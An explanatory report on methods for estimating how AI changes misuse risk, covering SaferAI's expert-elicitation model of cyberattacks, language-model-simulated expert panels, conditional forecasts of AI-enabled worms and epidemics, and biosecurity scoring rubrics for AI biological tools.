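An uplift trial measures how much AI helps at one or two steps of an attack, which leaves most terms in the expected-harm formula without estimates. Researchers can estimate the rest through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts give numerical estimates and state their uncertainty. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI published a method for building such estimates into a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

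The method has six steps:

1. Define the scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate every factor for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose AI benchmarks as indicators of how much help a given system could provide.
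5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a range for total annual harm.

For cyberattacks, the method's lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a national cyber unit. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others. They also dropped those where they did not expect AI to help attackers noticeably, which made it likely that most of the nine would show an increase in risk.

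### Ransomware against a small business

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group of about ten people, with around $1 million in resources, attacks a business with 75 to 250 employees. The group steals the company's data before locking the files, so that it can also threaten to publish the data. It hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000. The experts started from a figure of about 200 such attackers.

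The researchers took the stages of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. They kept only the stages an attack needs, so the attack fails if any one of them fails. Murray and colleagues give baseline estimates for three stages of a ransomware attack on a small business. The last row gives their product.

| Stage | Low estimate | Best guess | High estimate |
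|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting the data to steal | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 4% | 32% | 77% |

Suppose each of the 200 attackers makes 20 attempts a year and a fifth of attempts get through all the other stages (both figures are invented for illustration). The best guesses then give about 250 successful attacks and $25 million in ransoms a year. The low estimates give $3 million and the high ones $62 million, a twentyfold range from only three of the factors.

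That range is too wide, because all three stages are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values together. Each low estimate is meant to have a 5% chance of being too high. If the three stages are independent, only about one random draw in 8,000 would put all of them at or below their low estimates. The method therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying the extremes.

The researchers then chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The researchers linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks and chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

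### How the experts made their estimates

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), RAND researchers developed the method in the 1950s, and a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts imagined that attackers had full access to an AI, and that a particular benchmark task was the hardest one it could reliably solve. They then estimated the factor by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Asking for the range in this way is meant to reduce overconfidence.

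The experts first made their estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Afterward they made a second set of estimates alone and did not have to agree. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert made 50 estimates per round. To save time, the researchers did not ask about stages where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time, such as collecting data.

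The workshop produced arguments on both sides for most factors:

| Factor | Why AI might increase it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Newcomers could attack without joining an established ransomware group | Joining a group is the main obstacle, and victims take known groups more seriously |
| Attempts per attacker | AI could automate the slowest technical work | More attacks could attract unwanted attention |
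| Gaining administrator rights | Most small businesses have poorly configured defenses | Success depends mainly on the victim's security settings |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more valuable data and write more persuasive demands | Company policy often decides, and the police have professional negotiators |
| Size of the ransom | AI could find new ways to put pressure on victims | Attackers already base demands on what a company can afford |

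Several of these arguments are about criminals' incentives or victims' policies, which hacking puzzles do not test. Many of the experts said it was hard to use the benchmark to estimate the chance that a victim would pay.

### How far the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

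An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts did this by computing each expert's Spearman correlation between the width of the range and the estimate's distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were much better than others at recognizing when they might be wrong. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

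A minority of very high values skewed the human panel's estimates of total harm so much that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Reporting the median, or middle outcome, would make the danger look much smaller. The average is the right measure of expected harm, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether the most pessimistic experts are right.

### Simulated experts and the nine results

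Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers convened human experts for only the small-business ransomware scenario. For the others, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, imitate five different cybersecurity specialists based on written descriptions. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the model multiplies these factors, the gaps compound, and the human panel's estimates sometimes gave an increase in total harm more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones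 too.

The table shows how the estimated harm changed when attackers had AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to divert a company's payments | Up, by the most |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with purchased passwords | Up |
| One to three criminals | Phishing to steal and sell passwords | Up |
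| Group of about ten | Overloading a company's online services | Up |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against small businesses | Up |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
| Leading state-level team | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Up |
| Leading state-level team | Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Up |
| Top unit of a leading nation | Espionage against a defense contractor | Down |

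Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor explained the increases. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The phishing result deserves particular caution because phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. It is the largest increase in the table, yet the benchmarks are less relevant to phishing than to most of the other scenarios. The simulated experts gave sensible reasons for the increase, such as AI's ability to write personalized emails, but those reasons don't depend on the benchmark scores.

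The two decreases are not evidence that AI makes people safer. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The prompt published with the method encourages this view with instructions to allow for "real-world friction" and for mistakes that attackers fail to catch. The researchers also identified a statistical cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline's.

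A narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose an attacker in the baseline makes between 2 and 50 attempts a year, with a best guess of 5. The average, which counts the best guess four times, is (2 + 20 + 50) / 6 = 12. If a simulated expert estimates between 4 and 12 attempts with AI, with a best guess of 6, the average is (4 + 24 + 12) / 6, or about 6.7. The estimated number of attempts falls by 44%, even though the expert thinks AI helps.

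### The missing defenders

The nine models leave out defenders' use of AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, and they say others could add defense to the models. The models can still show a fall in harm, as two of them did, but only if AI hinders attackers or the ranges change. Because they cannot show AI lowering risk by improving defense, they cannot be used to tell whether a capability that helps both sides raises or lowers risk overall.

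The argument about speed is reasonable for the first months after a new capability appears, but weaker for annual harm over several years, because slow adoption would delay the benefit to defenders without eliminating it. Defenders could also cancel a doubling of harm by halving the attackers' chance of success at any one stage, since the probabilities of success at each stage multiply.

Some of the data for a defensive factor already exists. BountyBench also has tasks in which an AI agent must repair a flaw, but the researchers used only the tasks in which it must find one. In the results that Lorenz and Fritz reproduce, OpenAI's o3, working through a coding tool, succeeded at 90% of the repair tasks and 12.5% of the detection tasks. A repair protects a business only after the business installs it, so these results don't show that defenders gain more than attackers. But experts could have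 estimated the reduction in attackers' access from faster repairs, as they estimated the increase from better attack tools.

### Testing simulated experts against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz, one of whom also worked on the nine models, tested whether language models could stand in for expert panels more generally. Their simulated Delphi study uses five simulated experts with different descriptions. A language model acts as moderator and summarizes the arguments without naming anyone. The study takes minutes and costs about a thousandth as much as one with human experts.

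Nobody knows the true effect of AI on ransomware, so the researchers first tested the simulated experts on quantities with known values. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the experts the other agents' scores and a description of each agent, and asked them to estimate the missing score. They repeated this for every score on three benchmarks, with panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.87 to 0.95.

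These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line. The correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true score, so a high value does not guarantee accurate estimates. Some descriptions also contained hints, such as a reference to one agent's "near-zero performance" on cybersecurity tasks and a note that another agent's model had achieved the highest reported success on Cybench.

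When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to around zero. They take this as a sign that the simulated experts reason from evidence rather than simply recall published scores. But removing the names would also prevent recall, so the drop fits either explanation. Recall cannot explain all of the original correlation, because several of the agents used models released after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended.

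A convincing argument can lead to a poor estimate. In one example, a simulated expert reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 55%, and stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%, and so estimated its score at about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz present this estimate as reasonable and better informed than one made without the models' names. In their data, GPT-4o scored 12.5%.

### What agreement with human experts proves

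Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study. Those experts had estimated the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software, given a 25% chance without it. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human Panel A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

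GPT-5.1 was 5 points from Panel A, the closest of the four pairings of a simulated panel with a human one. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Panel A. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Claude's estimates were generally higher than Panel A's, which were generally higher than Panel B's, so Claude and Panel B could have been almost 30 points apart.

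Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the simulated estimates fall within the range of human judgments, but this was not true for every task. On one task, the simulated panels estimated a success rate of 51% to 61%, while the human panels estimated 30% to 39%. The human experts had suspected that this task was easier than its ranking suggested, which may explain the difference.

When the true value is unknown, agreement between a simulated panel and a human panel could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake. Language models learn from many of the reports that human experts read, so a mistake in those reports could affect both panels. Agreement does show that a simulated panel can reproduce human judgment cheaply, which is useful if the human judgment is good.

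Disagreement is easier to interpret. The two human panels estimated the same quantities and differed by 16.6 points on average, so at least one panel must have been wrong by an average of at least 8.3 points. That is a large error when the baseline is 25%, and it occurred despite careful elicitation.

Murray and colleagues suggest better tests, such as publishing predictions before an uplift trial and then comparing them with the result. They also note that their ransomware model predicts many more attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. The absence of such an increase would count against the model, although better defenses could also keep the number of attacks down.

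### How the choices affect the result

The baseline estimates come from police reports, security companies and the news, and the researchers often note that "source material is weak". Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide attacks. The figures mostly cover the two or three years before AI became common among criminals, but GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. If some attackers were already using AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated increase from AI is too small.

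Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly changing three of twelve baseline probabilities and sending them to an expert, who knew that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three, which the researchers regard as a success, but called two of them only "a little high". Those two were the chance of running malicious code, raised from 50% to 85%, and the chance of gaining administrator rights, raised from 70% to 90%. Together, these changes raise the chance of passing both stages from 35% to 77%, which more than doubles the estimated harm.

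A higher baseline also leaves less room for AI to help. A success rate of 50% can at most double, while one of 90% can rise by only a ninth. Under the 85% rule, the experts would not have been asked about either of the altered stages, and the model would have assumed that AI did not help with them. Someone who wanted the model to show a small increase could therefore start by overstating how successful criminals already are.

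The conversion of benchmark scores is just as sensitive. OpenAI's o3 solved five of BountyBench's 47 tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, which falls between the totals for the 14 easiest tasks (105) and the 15 easiest (120), so the researchers treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. One of their rules for Cybench assumes that an AI with a given success rate solves that share of the tasks, starting with the easiest. That rule would have given 5 here instead of 14. The ranking itself came largely from a language model, and o3 solved the 41st task but not the 1st, which suggests that the ranking is a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for AI.

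Multiplying the factors also compounds errors. If experts overestimated AI's effect on each of ten factors by 20%, the total would be about six times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but errors from a shared overestimate of AI's usefulness would not. The simulation handles part of this problem well by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together and makes the final range reflect the disagreement between experts.

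The models assume that attackers can use AI without any safeguards, which may overstate the harm. They also estimate only average damage, which may understate the harm if a few rare attacks cause most of the losses.

Anyone who runs such a model can change the answer in many ways, for example by choosing different scenarios, experts or conversion rules. Simulated experts make this easier, because someone can rewrite the prompt and rerun the panel until it gives a convenient result, while nine human experts would notice being asked the same 50 questions repeatedly. The AI company whose model plays the experts may also have an interest in the answer, though nothing suggests that this affected the nine models. Publishing the prompts, as SaferAI did with its method, lets others rerun the estimates with a different model or instructions. A regulator could require such a rerun, and also ask for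 the result under several baselines and conversion rules chosen before anyone has seen the totals.

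## Expert forecasts of harm with and without an AI capability

SaferAI's models multiply many estimates, so an error shared across the estimates can compound. Researchers can avoid this by asking forecasters to estimate total harm directly, once for a baseline world and once assuming that AI has gained a particular capability (a conditional forecast). The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the capability changes expected harm.

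### Computer worms in 2026

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from one machine to another by itself. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya locked up data around the world in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both worms used tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked. These tools could take over a common type of system without its users doing anything. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call such tools "elite exploits" and argue that the difficulty of making one is the main reason why less skilled attackers no longer launch major worms.

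They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, to estimate what would happen if AI removed that difficulty. In the baseline scenario, AI does not improve further. In the other scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that leading AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to make an elite exploit with three months of full-time effort. The forecasters also had to assume that these models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

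The researchers invited 33 people, and 21 answered in July and August 2025: 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts, two of whom took a shorter version. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Participants received a 16-page briefing but could not discuss their answers with each other. A second survey that winter covered only attackers' ability and willingness, and only four experts replied.

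| Median forecast for 2026 | Baseline | With the capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10bn or more, experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| Chance of a worm causing $10bn or more, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Total damage from worms, experts | $15bn | $67bn | 4.5 times |
| Total damage from worms, superforecasters | $10bn | $33bn | 3.3 times |

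Both groups thought the capability would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage. The increase was 29 percentage points for the experts and only 10 for the superforecasters, because the experts' baseline was higher. That baseline may have been too high. Halstead and Righetti estimate that only one worm since 2009, NotPetya, caused that much damage. This implies a chance of about 6% a year, half the experts' baseline, though a single event is weak evidence.

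The damage figures are less credible. Halstead and Righetti used the forecast probabilities to calculate the expected baseline damage from a first major worm. They got $2.4 billion a year from the experts' forecasts and $1 billion from the superforecasters', which roughly fits the historical record. When asked directly about total damage, the experts gave a figure six times higher and the superforecasters gave one ten times higher. Smaller worms and repeat attacks could explain some of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti still find the totals implausible.

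Very unlikely disasters probably account for much of the rest. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to expected damage. By comparison, a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $0.2 billion. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for a worm today is $150 billion, so the total depends heavily on a disaster several times larger than they think plausible.

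If forecasters overestimated damage by the same proportion with and without the AI capability, the error would cancel out of the ratio between the two forecasts but not out of the difference. The forecast two- to fivefold rise in damage is therefore easier to defend than the forecast increase of $52 billion (experts) or $23 billion (superforecasters).

Halstead and Righetti also built a model with far fewer parts than SaferAI's. It sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one would be willing to, which gives a probability p. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

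1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If only two classes of attacker posed a threat, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the combined probability would be 28%, slightly less than the sum because both might attack in the same year. The researchers multiplied the probability by their own estimates of the damage and estimated that the capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in expected damage a year. Experts and superforecasters disagreed about where the danger would come from, particularly how willing states would be to attack and how capable criminal groups are.

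Like SaferAI's models, the formula leaves out defenders' use of AI. The direct questions let forecasters count defenders' gains, but covered only the first year after the capability arrives. Halstead and Righetti expect that year to be bad for defenders. AI can help companies write fixes faster, but users still take time to install them, so risk would probably rise for the first few weeks or months. Software makers might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as programs that AI had checked before release replaced older ones. Forecasts for 2029 might therefore have shown a smaller increase, or even a decrease.

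The scenario also excludes worms that use AI to change their methods as they spread. A specialist quoted in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) thought that even small downloadable models could now direct such a worm.

### Disagreement over safeguards

Halstead and Righetti asked how the risk would change under two alternatives to unrestricted release. In one, companies keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse requests for exploits. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public gets one with safeguards. After that, anyone can download the unrestricted version.

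The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual estimates of the reduction varied widely. Forecasters generally expected refusals to stop mostly amateurs, and many worried that skilled groups would steal the model and remove its safeguards. Many also doubted that defenders could repair enough software in four months, and some thought the later release would cancel the benefit.

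Refusals also withhold help from defenders, and Halstead and Righetti consider it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the capability.

### Biological risk

In an earlier study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked similar questions about biology. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without conditions and then for a series of possible AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

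| Assumption | Chance of epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are a requirement that companies keep leading models on their own servers, protection against jailbreaks, and a law making suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The experts expected these together to remove about 90% of the increase, so they were much more optimistic about safeguards than many of the forecasters in the worm study. Unlike the worm policies, the biological safeguards include a check on physical materials.

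The forecasts in the second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Good advice on a test might help an attacker, but an AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus should increase the risk more, because it has already overcome much of the practical difficulty. Yet the forecast for that AI is slightly lower. The experts may have been reacting to the idea of much more capable AI in general and paying less attention to the particular capability.

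The forecasts also count only epidemics that people cause. AI that helps virologists troubleshoot experiments could speed up vaccines against natural outbreaks, but any lives saved that way would not affect the result.

### Surveys of AI risk in general

Larger surveys usually ask broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts estimated that, if current practices continue, 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10%.

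These ratings could help a government decide which problems to examine first, but they do not show whether any capability raises or reduces risk. The two scenarios differ in how people manage AI, and neither removes a capability. Categories such as "weapons & cyberattacks" also combine many capabilities. The ratings are difficult to combine even if they are treated as probabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the ratings are not enough to work out how much lower.

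Surveys can also ask people directly whether AI raises or reduces risk. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, although more than 80% thought it would very likely improve every defensive task listed. These answers give a direction for AI in general, but not the size of the effect or a separate estimate for each capability.

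### Forecasts compared with results

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of worms and epidemics, but forecasters have also predicted outcomes that are now known. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI.

| Median prediction | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
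| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists, who predicted the smallest relative gain, came closest on uplift. This may be luck, because there were only 17 virologists and none of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant. The trial was also too imprecise to rule out the doubling that the superforecasters predicted.

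The result changed forecasters' estimates of real-world risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. METR still considers the predictions valuable because they gave people something to compare the result with.

Forecasts of what AI models can do have tended instead to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022, including 38 predictions that the Institute could check by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. However, the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the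 superforecasters, and that models scored much higher than expected on tests such as MMLU and QuALITY.

Forecasters in both conditional studies appear to have underestimated how soon AI would reach the capability in question. Most participants in the biological study expected AI not to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Halstead and Righetti's median expert expected AI to reach the worm study's threshold in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (their report gives both sets of dates). They now think these forecasts look conservative. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti do not think any model has met the threshold, because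 Anthropic has not publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards, but they cannot rule out that a downloadable equivalent would meet it.

The record therefore gives little reason to trust one type of forecaster over the other. It also suggests that people expect dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they do and, judging from one trial, overestimate their effects. The first error lowers estimates of expected harm and the second raises them, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

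### When a capability is a sign of other changes

The virology forecast allows a rough test of a conditional estimate, because a model has since met the condition. If forecasters took the 1.5% estimate literally, their unconditional forecasts for 2028 should have risen toward it. But Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel after o3 had matched the virologists, and its median forecast was 0.3%. The panel was a different group of people, and some of them may not have known about o3 or may have trusted its safeguards. Still, the later forecast does not seem to reflect the fivefold increase in the conditional estimate.

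One possible explanation is that a capability can be a sign of other changes as well as a cause of harm. A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely harm is if AI has the capability, but a decision about releasing a model depends on how much the capability would change harm with everything else unchanged. These two quantities can be very different when the condition would come as a surprise. For example, someone who expects elite exploits from AI in 2031 but is asked to suppose they arrive in 2025 has to imagine a world where AI has progressed much faster. Attackers in that world would probably have other new tools too.

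In this hypothetical example, the capability multiplies the risk of a major worm by 1.5, whether AI progress is fast or slow.

| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of progress | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the capability appears | 80% | 5% |
| Worm risk without the capability | 20% | 4% |
| Worm risk with the capability | 30% | 6% |

If the capability appears, there is an 80% chance that progress is fast, and the risk of a worm is about 25%. If it does not appear, progress is almost certainly slow, and the risk is about 5%. An accurate conditional forecast would therefore put the risk five times higher with the capability than without it. Blocking the capability would cut the risk by a third, not by the four-fifths a regulator might expect.

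Some forecasters in the worm study noted that the capability could also be a sign that criminal groups and states had become more capable. The estimate should include the added risk from these groups if the same AI made them more capable, but not if they would have improved anyway. The study's baseline makes this problem worse because it assumes that all AI progress stops, not only progress on exploits. The bias can also go the other way, since forecasters who expect a dangerous capability to prompt tighter security might give conditional forecasts that understate the capability's own effect.

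Questions about safeguards have less of this problem because they compare two policies in the same imagined world. Researchers could ask about capabilities similarly, by describing a single level of AI progress and asking how much harm to expect if developers release the capability and how much if they withhold it. Forecasters might still struggle to imagine the second case, since a model good enough at programming to write exploits would be useful to attackers in other ways.

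### Small panels, rare events and manipulation

The worm study had only six to eight experts, so its median depends on the one or two people in the middle, and one more participant could shift it noticeably. Parry and colleagues' panel was larger, but a median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Their median forecast for the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, while a quarter of forecasters put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range.

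The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's predictions. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but some of it may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Halstead and Righetti tried to prevent anchoring by leaving their own estimates out of the briefing. But the briefing was a shortened version of a report arguing that elite exploits are the main obstacle, so the forecasters' agreement is not very surprising. Halstead and Righetti would now prefer to share their estimates, which would make disagreements easier to understand but anchoring more likely.

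Forecasts of rare events are very hard to check, because a year without an epidemic would be almost as likely at a risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%. Nobody will be able to score the worm study's conditional forecasts, because AI did not meet the condition at the end of 2025. Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams, because Righetti co-wrote the worm study, the biological study and the Active Site trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute took part in the forecasting for all three.

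Anyone who commissions such a survey could influence the result without asking people to lie. A panel of only experts would have reported a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm, and a panel of only superforecasters 15%. Asking about total damage produced much higher baseline figures than asking about a single large attack. A company could also ask about a capability slightly beyond what its own model can do, then dismiss a worrying forecast as irrelevant to its release. Publishing the wording, the list of invited groups and the capability condition before the survey would make this harder, as would publishing every anonymous answer alongside the medians.

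Another safeguard is to include questions whose answers will soon be known and give more weight to the people who do well on them. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The difference is modest given the 200-fold range, and skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

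## Scoring rubrics in biosecurity

Surveying forecasters about hundreds of technologies is slow because they need a detailed scenario for each capability. Biosecurity specialists often use scoring rubrics instead. Assessors rate each technology on a fixed list of criteria, such as how easy it is to obtain, and combine the ratings into an overall level of concern. This helps a government decide what to examine first. The scores have no unit such as deaths or dollars, so a score of 4 need not mean twice as much expected harm as a score of 2.

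### Ratings in words

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, set out an influential rubric in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). Assessors rate a technology's risk of misuse by how accessible it is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon misuse could happen. They also rate its governability, meaning how well governments and others could control it. This depends on whether the technology consists of equipment or information, how mature it is, how many fields it combines, how fast it is advancing and how widely it has spread internationally. Each rating is high, medium or low. Specialists applied the rubric to more than a dozen technologies, from building viral genomes to stimulating the brain with magnetic fields.

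Three of the misuse criteria roughly match the terms in the expected-harm formula. Accessibility affects the number of attempts, ease of misuse affects their chance of success, and magnitude is the damage per success. Governability is separate, because equally dangerous technologies can differ greatly in how easy they are to control. A government can license a machine that only a few companies make, but it has much less control over a method that anyone can read about.

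For *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine assessed what attackers might do with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their components. The committee considered how usable the technology is, how well the resulting weapon would work, what expertise and resources an attacker would need, and how well society could prevent, detect and respond to an attack. Members rated their concern on a verbal scale from low to high, then ranked the capabilities by qualitative judgment. They were most concerned about people re-creating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful substances inside the body.

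The committee considered how society could respond to an attack, so good vaccines or fast detection could lower its concern. But its ratings, like the forecasts of human-caused epidemics, leave out any lives the technology might save in natural outbreaks.

Ranking by judgment lets experts allow for unusual cases, such as an attack that would be devastating but has one nearly impossible step. But outsiders cannot tell how much each criterion counted, so they cannot repeat the ranking or find out what would change it.

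### The 2025 index of biological AI tools

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe used a more formal procedure for their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025). Unlike chatbots, these tools work directly with biological data, for example to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers found and assessed the tools.

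The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 tools: 890 through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through a targeted search. They judged that 367 might have leading capabilities and chose 57 of these to assess in detail. They rated each on two groups of criteria, misuse-relevant capabilities and "maturity and availability", and combined the ratings into a composite score.

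RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

A hypothetical tool might predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, an ability RAND mentions in describing the Red group. The researchers might find it through its developers' published paper, classify it under predicting the properties of pathogens and, if it were among the leading tools, include it in the 57. They would then rate how much its predictions could help someone misuse a virus, how well developed it is and who can obtain it. High ratings on all three would presumably make it Red.

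The same tool could help vaccine developers prepare for future strains, but neither group of criteria gives it credit for that. Zakaria lists cost-benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. Until then, a Red rating is a reason to look more closely at a tool, not evidence that the tool raises risk overall. (Funders of defensive technologies, who have to judge protective value, use criteria of their own.)

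GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends that governments start with regular reviews of published evidence, because testing these tools directly is often unsafe. To find out whether a tool could design a dangerous new virus, someone might have to make the virus and test it, which would be expensive and could create the danger they were trying to assess.

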